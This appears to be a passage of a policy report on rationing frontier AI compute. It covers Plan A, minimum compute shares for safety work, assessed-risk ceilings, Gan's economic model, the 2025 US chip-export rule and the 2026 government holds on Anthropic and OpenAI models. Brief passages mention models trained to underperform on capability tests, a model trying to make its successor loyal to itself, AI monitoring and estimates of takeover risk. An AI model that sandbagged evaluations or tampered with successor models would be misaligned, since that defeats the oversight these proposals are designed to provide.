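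Plan A has its own versions of the evaluation and security conditions. Before deploying a model, developers study it to make a safety case, and regulators and outside risk assessors judge the dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that the plan considers a scenario in which flawed safety cases are approved. The data centres have so little outgoing bandwidth that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch the models and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. An incident-reporting rule would add less under Plan A than elsewhere, because a company could hardly hide an accident in a research cluster whose activity it has to publish.

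These duties are strict, but they apply to every permit holder and don't affect how the permits are divided. A developer that barely meets them pays the same per permit as one that goes well beyond them. The auction may even favour the developer that does less, since the other has spent money on precautions that it could have bid. A government could admit only developers with good safety records to the auction, but someone would then have to judge the records.

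*Executive summary* also points out that Plan A does little to reward safety research. A company that must publish its discoveries can't profit much from them, whether they are safety techniques or faster training methods. The group's second proposal addresses this by requiring companies to spend compute on safety.

### Who decides which uses to allow

A permit to build compute is worth much less if the holder doesn't know how it may use that compute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A includes almost nothing on how the two governments would agree which uses to permit, although the plan explains in detail how they would watch each other's compute and how each could destroy the other's.

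The critic's main example comes from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while customers use it. The company has to publish its research, so the whole world notices. Chinese regulators think the work is fine. American regulators and risk assessors want to ban it, because a safety case based on testing a model before release gives little assurance if the model can pick up new abilities afterwards. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain and threaten, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

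A treaty is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable, which the critic says the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes does. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but argued that openness and case-by-case negotiation would still greatly improve on the present. The critic answered that governments might refuse to sign without clearer procedures, since each would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy.

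The reply is reasonable as a comparison with having no agreement, but it doesn't help a company decide how much to bid. The Chinese company in the example could have paid for its permits, built its data centre and then lost the use it had planned. It would also bear the risk that the deal collapses. Under Plan A the two countries put their new data centres where the other side can easily reach them, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the new compute is lost if the agreement ends. Bidders would presumably pay less for permits with these risks.

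The objection concerns decisions between governments. The critic accepts that Plan A explains in detail how national regulators could bind companies, and in the interview Kokotajlo describes a system in which each country regulates its own companies. But the two levels are hard to separate, because a national regulator can't promise a developer that it may use its share of compute for continual learning if another government can still demand a ban.

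Plan A does set some limits by type of use. The critic reports that it would allow the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide to serve consumers without keeping any record of what they typed. It would allow 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion with no such guarantee. The critic worries that governments could in principle read almost everything people do with AI. The same author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private portion.

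### Splitting each company's compute

By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes how it could do this. The authors wrote it in about a week, in response to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and call the proposals tentative.

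The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. To let training resume, the authors suggest minimum shares for particular uses of compute. Their example has three parts:

- At least 70 percent of a company's compute serves outside customers.
- At least 25 percent goes to safety research that the company publishes, or to AI safety nonprofits.
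- The remaining 5 percent is available for capability work, which includes training stronger models and running experiments.

The large customer share lets companies keep earning money while they do less research, but it creates a loophole. An outside firm could rent the compute, use it to generate training data and sell the data back. Companies would therefore have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on their customers' data. Auditors from the government or independent organisations, with the same access as privileged employees, would check that the compute was really serving customers. If the penalties were harsh enough, the AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough.

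Kokotajlo had suggested a cruder version in July, in which 80 percent of compute would go to customers and 20 percent to all research and development. It is easier to audit, but a company could use the whole 20 percent for capabilities.

These are all percentages of a company's own compute. A company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles the compute it may spend on capability work, so the minimums slow a company down without limiting how large it becomes. They also don't move compute from one company to another. Under a national allowance, they would apply within each developer's share. If a country had 10^27 FLOP a year for all AI work and one developer held a fifth of it, that developer would have to use 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for customers and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for safety research. That would leave 10^25 FLOP for capability work, just enough for one training run at the threshold where ControlAI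 would require a licence.

The AI Futures Project would also have the government measure how capable the companies' internal models are, and change the minimums if progress is too fast or too slow. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. The project expects auditors to catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

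Instead of setting the minimums, the government could restrict which models companies use in their own AI research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most at high capability, where the AI Futures Project thinks the danger is greatest. Auditors would have to decide what counts as using a model for AI research.

### Why publication stands in for a definition of safety research

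A rule that reserves a quarter of a company's compute for safety research seems to need a definition of safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could apply one, because the company knows far more about its work than the regulator does, and most research is probably part safety work and part capabilities work. For instance, a better method for getting a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

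The AI Futures Project's solution is to check whether a company has published the work it did with its safety compute. If the company used that compute to develop a faster training method, it would have to publish the method, and competitors could use it without doing the research. The company would do better to develop the method with its own 5 percent. Checking for publication also makes the auditor's job much easier, since anyone can see whether code and results are public.

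Too much openness would make the research less useful, because good safety experiments often need a company's production code and best model designs, which the company will leave out if it has to publish them. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes introducing the rule gradually. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies used all of it for capabilities instead. Companies would publish all results and most code, with exceptions approved in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and ensure that any progress on capabilities was disclosed. If the arrangement produced useful safety work, the government could raise the minimum to 25 percent.

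The incentive seems sound for a company that is ahead. It is weaker for one that is behind, or that gains from being first to use a discovery even if everyone learns of it a month later. Publication also spreads any advance in capabilities to the whole industry. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that safety compute would speed up capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to capability work would. If several companies publish, each would benefit from the others' advances as well as its own, so the true figure could be higher.

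The AI Futures Project considers a second method competitive with publication. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much it could improve the company's frontier models. This avoids leaks, but it requires the judgments that publication was meant to make unnecessary.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Limits on compute are a rough way of limiting danger, so the AI Futures Project also proposes regulating danger directly. Each frontier company would give several independent assessors the same access as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and a weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below a ceiling.

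The authors illustrate the ceiling with an example:

1. The assessors judge that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
2. They judge that moving at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover.
3. They judge that the regime could reduce this to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.
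4. Three frontier companies share the 40 percent, which comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

The last step works if the 40 percent risk is spread evenly over the original 18 months. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. For a 60 percent chance of getting through all of them safely, the risk in each company-month must be 1 − 0.60^(1/54), or about 0.94 percent. The same calculation for the 75 percent risk at full speed gives about 2.5 percent.

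The result depends on the length of the period, which a regime that works by slowing companies down would lengthen. If the period grew from 18 months to 30, holding the total risk to 40 percent would require a ceiling just under 0.6 percent. The authors add that early months are probably less dangerous than later ones, so the maximum for any single month would have to be above the average.

All of the inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project offers them as examples and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also admits that a 1 percent monthly risk is enormous. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or some 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome could include human extinction.

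The assessors would need to define clearly what they were estimating. If takeover is defined as a billion deaths, governments may lose the power to intervene long before the assessors can say it has happened. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on. The assessors would also have little existing practice to build on. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a risk report based on access that companies gave it voluntarily, but the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

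### Favouritism and the reward for safer methods

The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its options, but also the easiest to abuse. Minimum shares apply equally to every frontier company, so it sees no way for a government to use them to punish a company it dislikes. An official could take a bribe to ignore a violation, but others could discover the violation by comparing the company's records with the rule. A biased risk assessment is much harder to expose. If an assessor puts a company's risk at 1.3 percent and the ceiling is 1 percent, the company has to cut back, and it can't prove that an honest assessor would have said 0.9 percent.

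The AI Futures Project's point about proof is strong, and it applies even more to a capped allowance, where a high risk estimate for one company could free compute for its rivals. The claim that a uniform rule can't be turned against anyone goes too far. Under the proposed scheme, auditors decide which code a company may withhold, and the government can change the minimums. A uniform minimum can also hurt one company more than another. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers, while a rival that mostly does research might have to leave chips idle. A hostile government could raise the minimum to hurt that rival, but it would have to do so openly, and its favoured companies would have to obey the same rule. After the Trump administration's clashes with Anthropic, developers have some reason to value that protection.

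The argument for risk assessment is that it rewards safety measures that a fixed percentage does not. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to humans. Under the minimums, the company could keep using the model as long as it spent no more than 5 percent of its compute on capability work. Under a risk ceiling, it would have to withdraw the model or find a convincing fix. A company would also get credit under the ceiling for monitoring its models heavily, or for giving a named person the authority to shut one down. Companies might agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because each would get a lower risk estimate.

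With a constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AIs are good enough to help with safety research. A ceiling on risk would allow fast progress early and slow it down as the danger grew.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of risk assessment apart from bias. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. An assessment that looks only a few months ahead gives little credit for research that pays off years later, and it may neglect the risk that a rival steals or copies a model. The approach would also require competent assessors whom the government took seriously. The project would therefore start with the simpler rules and move to risk assessment as the government gained experience.

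### Gan's model: who gives up the compute

If a company has to use more compute for safety, it has less for everything else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds an economic model of this tradeoff for a single AI lab. At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

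A regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible under two limits. The first, a customer-service budget, caps the value of the services customers lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The second is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

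In the risk model, every month that a capable AI is in use adds some risk, as does every gain in capability, however gradual. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, so it does the most good early on.

In the baseline, the lab moves compute from customers to safety, doing more of this early in the takeoff. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, the policy reduces it to 14 percent. In both cases, the policy removes a little under half of the risk that would have accumulated. Gan also tested policies that cut capability research as well, and the best of them lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

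The 75 percent and the 18-month takeoff come from the AI Futures Project's example, so the model doesn't independently support them. Gan also assumes the starting shares, the size of the service budget and the 12-month limit. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research at the end of the takeoff is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. A square-root formula sets how much customers value additional services. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, and the reduction of 24 percentage points is best read as conditional on all these assumptions.

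One equation determines how much a cut in research slows the lab down:

rate of capability progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Here K is the lab's total compute, x is the share it uses for capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. Because of the square root, halving the research share reduces the rate to about 71 percent of its previous value. The AI Futures Project's minimums would cut the share from 50 percent to 5 percent, reducing the rate to about 32 percent of its previous value. With Gan's figures for the growth of compute, the 18-month takeoff would then last about 33 months, a delay of about 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit.

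Gan's baseline also differs from the AI Futures Project's minimums on which uses should lose compute. The minimums take compute from capability research and give customers more. Gan finds that taking it from customers usually does less harm if the lab can give them its research chips once the takeoff is finished, because slowing research would then delay a large improvement in service. The baseline's threshold is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff. Below that, the lab should cut capability research too.

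The conclusion reverses if research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, and Gan reports that one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 put at least 73 percent of its compute spending outside paying customers. For a lab like that, cutting research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, loses less value than cutting service. The proposal also looks drastic by these accounts, because the lab would have to raise the share it spends on paying customers from at most 27 percent to 70 percent. A larger service budget also favours cutting research, because customers who have already given up a lot of compute place a higher value on what remains.

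Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing constant shares before it knows how well safety research works, provided that safety work has no spillovers into capabilities. Spillovers change how much a rule burdens customers, and so which divisions of compute fit within the service budget. If the AI Futures Project is right that its safety minimum would add the equivalent of another 5 percent of compute to capability work, Gan's equation gives a takeoff of about 28 months instead of 33. That would bring the delay back within the 12-month limit, but it would also give the lab five months less to build up safety knowledge. A regulator that fixed the safety share at 25 percent before measuring the spillovers could therefore misjudge both the delay and the danger, which is a good reason to begin with the 5 percent trial.

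## US schemes of 2025 that offered chips and building sites in return for security

The AI Futures Project's designs have not been put into practice. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the United States issued two measures that came closer to a working scheme. One limited how many AI chips most countries could import, and let companies with strong security exceed the limit. The other offered federal land for data centres to companies that accepted conditions on security and model testing. The Trump administration dropped both within seven months.

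### How the AI Diffusion Rule rationed chips

The first measure, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It wanted the largest training clusters to be in places where China and other adversaries were unlikely to get hold of the chips or the models. The rule therefore required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location:

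- Buyers based in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, needed no licence as long as they certified that they would not pass the chips on.
- Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal.
- Buyers everywhere else came under a national limit. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries in this position at about 120.

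The Bureau measured the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country's limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The US government could double that limit if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

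Like the permits in Plan A, this limit applied to hardware and did not restrict how intensively a country could use its chips. A country's whole allocation, run as a single cluster at 40 percent of its top speed, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The limit covered only working chips in the country, so a chip that broke or left the country no longer counted.

The Bureau used security to decide which companies could escape the national limit, but chips within each country's limit went to whoever applied first. It would presume in favour of each licence application until the country reached its limit, and would then refuse the rest. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, which would have made it harder for companies to reserve chips they had no firm plan to buy. But a careless company could still have obtained chips ahead of a careful one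 by applying earlier.

An exception for small buyers let each buyer outside the embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to the Bureau. The exception spared small firms the cost of high security. These orders apparently didn't use up any of the national limit, since the Bureau counted only licensed chips towards it.

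### What approval was worth in chips

A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", meaning a data centre owner that the US government had vetted in advance. Companies from almost any country not under embargo could apply for national approval, which covered one country at a time. Each company's limit in each country started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose in steps to 5,064 million in 2027. The Bureau chose these limits to keep an approved company about 12 months behind the cluster size the Bureau expected the most advanced models to need.

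| Buyer in a country with a national limit | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers without approval, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gives assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One nationally approved company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One nationally approved company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
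| One nationally approved company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Suppose a cloud company in Warsaw wanted to build a large data centre there. Poland was not among the 18 allies, so without approval the company could get at most 50,000 H100s under licence, and only if nobody else in Poland got any, because that was the limit for the whole country. With approval it could have 320,000 by 2027. The extra 270,000 chips would cost over $8 billion at 2025 prices, so the company could have spent a great deal on security and still found approval worthwhile. With approval in a second country, it could have had another 320,000 there.

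Approving the Warsaw company would have taken no compute from its rivals, because approved companies' chips didn't count towards the national limit and a country could have any number of approved companies. This is the biggest difference between the rule and a capped national compute allowance. One approved company could use six times as much compute as the whole national limit, and another in the same country could do the same. The Bureau could allow this because it cared mainly about where chips were and who controlled them.

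Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could instead apply for universal approval, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They could put no more than 25 percent of the compute they owned outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore place up to 250,000 outside the group, with at most 70,000 in one country, while a company with 100,000 could place only 7,000 in one country. Percentage limits like these favour companies that are already large, and a regulator that set shares as a percentage of past use would favour them too.

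### The security and reporting conditions

The conditions ran to 19 numbered paragraphs. Some of them concerned China directly. An approved company could have no ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies and could not depend on advanced Chinese chips. Most of the rest would suit a domestic scheme too:

- An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met demanding federal security standards, based on those for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data.
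- Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes.
- The company had to vet staff with unescorted access and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or sabotage.
- It had to store the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more on machines that held no other organisation's data.
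- It had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that reached those weights. If a thief could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow, reviewed set of functions.

The last condition expresses a security aim as a number. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them steadily over six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second. Any interface that legitimately needed to send data faster than that would have needed the extra restrictions. An auditor can check this without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

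Other conditions required more judgment. A company needed either a credible plan for meeting security standards or a record of meeting them, and the same for respecting human rights. For universal approval, the Bureau promised not to add to the published requirements and aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. It made no such promise about national approval, where it could add requirements to suit the location. One paragraph of the rule also made national approval depend on an agreement between the two governments, so the Warsaw company might have met every standard and still been refused for lack of one. Another part of the rule treated the agreement as optional.

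Approved companies had to report twice a year on the chips they had received, and those with national approval had to list their customers. A separate count of chips at each facility was due every February and August. If chips were stolen or tampered with in transit, the company had 30 days to tell the Bureau. It also had to tell the Bureau whenever it failed to meet any of the conditions.

The penalties could have undermined that last duty. A company that broke the conditions could lose its approval in one country or everywhere, and the Bureau could refuse it further chips. The rule did not match penalties to breaches, so a company reporting a gap in its staff vetting couldn't know whether it risked a warning or its whole supply. Revocation would also have mainly affected future orders, since the Bureau had no easy way to switch off chips already running in Warsaw.

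The rule contained security and reporting conditions but no safety evaluations. The closest it came was a restriction on use, which barred approved companies from training a model with 10^26 operations or more outside the United States and the allied countries without the Bureau's permission. Nobody had to test whether such a model could help build a weapon. The rule is therefore evidence that officials can write security conditions into a limit on compute, but it gives no example of conditions based on test results.

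### Objections, withdrawal and what followed

NVIDIA and the European Commission both objected on the day the rule came out. NVIDIA argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies, and the Commission argued that the EU as a whole was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the aim of keeping advanced chips in secure data centres but objected to the limits on quantity, which he thought would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. The Federal Register (2025) lists 67 public comments on the rule.

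These objections were mostly about the ranking of countries and the limits themselves. Microsoft's position is the most relevant to a compute allowance, because a large company was willing to accept the security conditions if the cap were removed. Established companies might well take the same view of a domestic cap. The diplomatic objection would matter less, since a domestic regulator wouldn't have to rank countries, as the US did when it placed Poland below Spain.

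Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had begun to rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The formal repeal took longer. The list of allied countries was still in the regulations on 28 July, according to a commercial copy, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). The accompanying list of countries that had given assurances was empty.

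No company ever had to meet the conditions, and the strictest ones, on data centre security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, were not due until January 2026. The rule may have led some companies to prepare, but there is no evidence on whether approval would have improved anyone's security. It is also unknown whether the Bureau could have vetted applicants quickly or would have been willing to revoke a large company's approval.

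The Bureau issued guidance in place of the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice to industry on preventing diversion, and guidance on Chinese advanced chips. None of these set national limits on chip quantities. The government went back to deciding large exports case by case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. By June 2026 the department was also applying export controls to AI models.

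The Gulf approvals kept the exchange of chips for security, without the published schedule of limits. This gives officials more freedom to tailor conditions to each buyer, but other companies can't look up what the same deal would require. The old rule at least let the Warsaw company predict how many chips it could buy.

### Federal land with conditions attached

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January 2025. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their land that could hold a frontier AI data centre. The departments were to invite proposals by the end of March, close the competition within 30 days and announce any winners by the end of June. Winners were meant to start building by January 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027.

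Any organisation outside the federal government could compete. Applicants had to name the site they wanted and submit plans for financing, construction, labour standards, security and the AI training they would do there. The order also contained a modest set-aside for smaller organisations. The departments were to choose at least one proposal from a consortium of two or more small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified consortium applied, and to help such organisations apply. They also had to consult the Attorney General about how their choices would affect competition.

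Security was one of 16 criteria for choosing the winners. The others included financing, staff, energy efficiency, experience of similar construction, and whether the applicant had already won another site. The order did not weight the criteria, so an applicant with excellent security could have lost to one with better financing, and would have struggled to show that the decision was wrong. Officials using a similar list to divide a compute allowance would have the same discretion.

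After winning, a company would have had to accept a lease with ten sets of terms. Several of these had nothing to do with AI safety. For example, the company had to pay all the costs and supply enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. The terms closest to safety conditions were these:

- The company had to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which would protect model weights as well as buildings. The Commerce Department would choose the standards through its standards agency and the AI Safety Institute.
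- The data centre's owner or operator had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. It would cover joint research and evaluations of models developed, run or stored at the site, to assess risks to national security and other significant risks.
- The company had to report who was investing in the site and its models, and limit the involvement of anyone whom the departments rejected on national security grounds.
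- It had to help the government assess, at regular intervals, what models developed there meant for national security.

The evaluation term went further than anything in the AI Diffusion Rule, since it required companies to let a government body help test their models. However, it set no result that a model had to achieve. The order did not require training to stop or the lease to end if the AI Safety Institute found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The terms also included nothing about reporting safety incidents, although the security standards might have covered breaches. A condition that only requires cooperation is easy to enforce, because an official can see whether the company took part, but it does less to keep a dangerous model from being trained.

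The owner also had to plan to offer computing power to start-ups and small firms, on non-discriminatory terms, once the data centre was running. It only had to offer what was not reserved for frontier training or other purposes. Since the owner would decide how much to reserve, it could have met this term with very little compute.

The order gave the government fairly weak leverage, because a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land. Under a national compute allowance, developers would have no such alternative, so the same terms would put much more pressure on them.

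President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through another executive order, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. The new order directed the Commerce Department to offer financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, to qualifying data centre projects. No company appears to have signed a lease under the earlier order before it was revoked so, as with the chip rule, the conditions ended before anyone could observe how a company behaved under them.

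### Why competing companies may spend too little on security

In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes regions of the United States where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, each drawing as much power as several nuclear plants. The government would speed up environmental permits, move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues, and help finance new kinds of power plant. In return, developers and computing firms would commit to security strong enough to resist a foreign state.

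Fist argues that the market will not produce this security on its own. The public has a strong interest in keeping powerful models from hostile governments, but developers are racing one another, and one that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind those that don't.

Suppose such security would delay any developer by four months. Two rivals that both accept the delay stay level, but one that accepts it alone falls four months behind. Each would therefore rather skip the work whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither model could be stolen. Now suppose a developer in a special zone gets its permits a year sooner. Security then becomes the better commercial choice, because the developer can spend four months on it and still finish eight months ahead of a rival outside the zone.

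Theft of a model harms its developer, so developers already have some reason to protect their models. Fist's argument depends only on the public losing more than the developer would. That seems right for a model that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, because most of the harm would fall on people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. Belfield reports that no company had reached security level SL3 in 2024, which fits the argument but could also mean that the necessary methods were not ready.

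A simpler answer to the race would be to require the same security of every developer. Nobody would fall behind a domestic rival, and the government would not have to offer faster permits in return for compliance. But every developer would lose four months to foreign developers, which is presumably why Fist prefers a bargain that speeds up construction. That bargain works only while permits outside the zones stay slow. If the government speeds up permits for everyone, as the Trump administration has tried to do, it has less to offer developers in return for security.

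Deciding how much security is enough is also a problem. Fist judged that the requirements in Executive Order 14141 were not sufficient to keep strategically important AI technology from adversaries. He wanted defence and intelligence agencies to write better specifications, test the data centres by attacking them, and screen staff and equipment. The standard that companies would have to meet was therefore still incomplete. A developer might build to the first version and then have to make expensive changes to keep its place in the zone.

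The zones would also increase total compute, whereas a cap limits it. The underinvestment argument still applies under a cap. A regulator could reward a secure developer with a larger share of the allowance instead of an earlier permit, and this reward would not lose its value if permitting got faster.

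## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

The schemes of January 2025 had long lists of published conditions, but no company had to meet them. In 2026, by contrast, the US government held back models from two leading developers without publishing the standard it was applying. Officials were deciding who could use finished models and had no capped total to divide. The events are therefore poor evidence about rationing, but good evidence of how officials behave when they can withhold something valuable from an AI company and no published rule limits them.

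### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that Anthropic held the model back because it could expose weaknesses in critical systems, and that concern about the model prompted an executive order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have given the government 90 days with each new model before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and it gives the government up to 30 days.

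The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could show those models to the government early and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive them before the public. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

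Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could have access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had just released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching both models off for everyone. Lutnick's letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards.

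On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June too, but only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI would go ahead the following day, about two weeks after the partners got access.

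On 3 August the White House said that the voluntary framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. One of them is a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

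### How an export-control letter stopped a release

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency behind the AI Diffusion Rule, usually restricts exports through published regulations. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter is private and takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. They normally concern particular customers, and a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

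The letter affected people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could obey only by cutting off Americans as well.

It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers to prompts but never the model's weights or code. The Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules on deemed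 exports already exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, a hacking tool. But he adds that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

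A regulator dividing compute among developers probably could not rely on export law, which provides no obvious power over an American developer's chips inside the United States. The regulator would need its own statute, in which Congress could set the procedures in advance.

### What review Anthropic could get

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. The restriction, as quoted in News Times (2026), applied "until further notice", and the company could apply for individual licences in the meantime. Individual licences would have been impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

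S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications, so approving an exception to the ban would have involved more officials than banning the models did.

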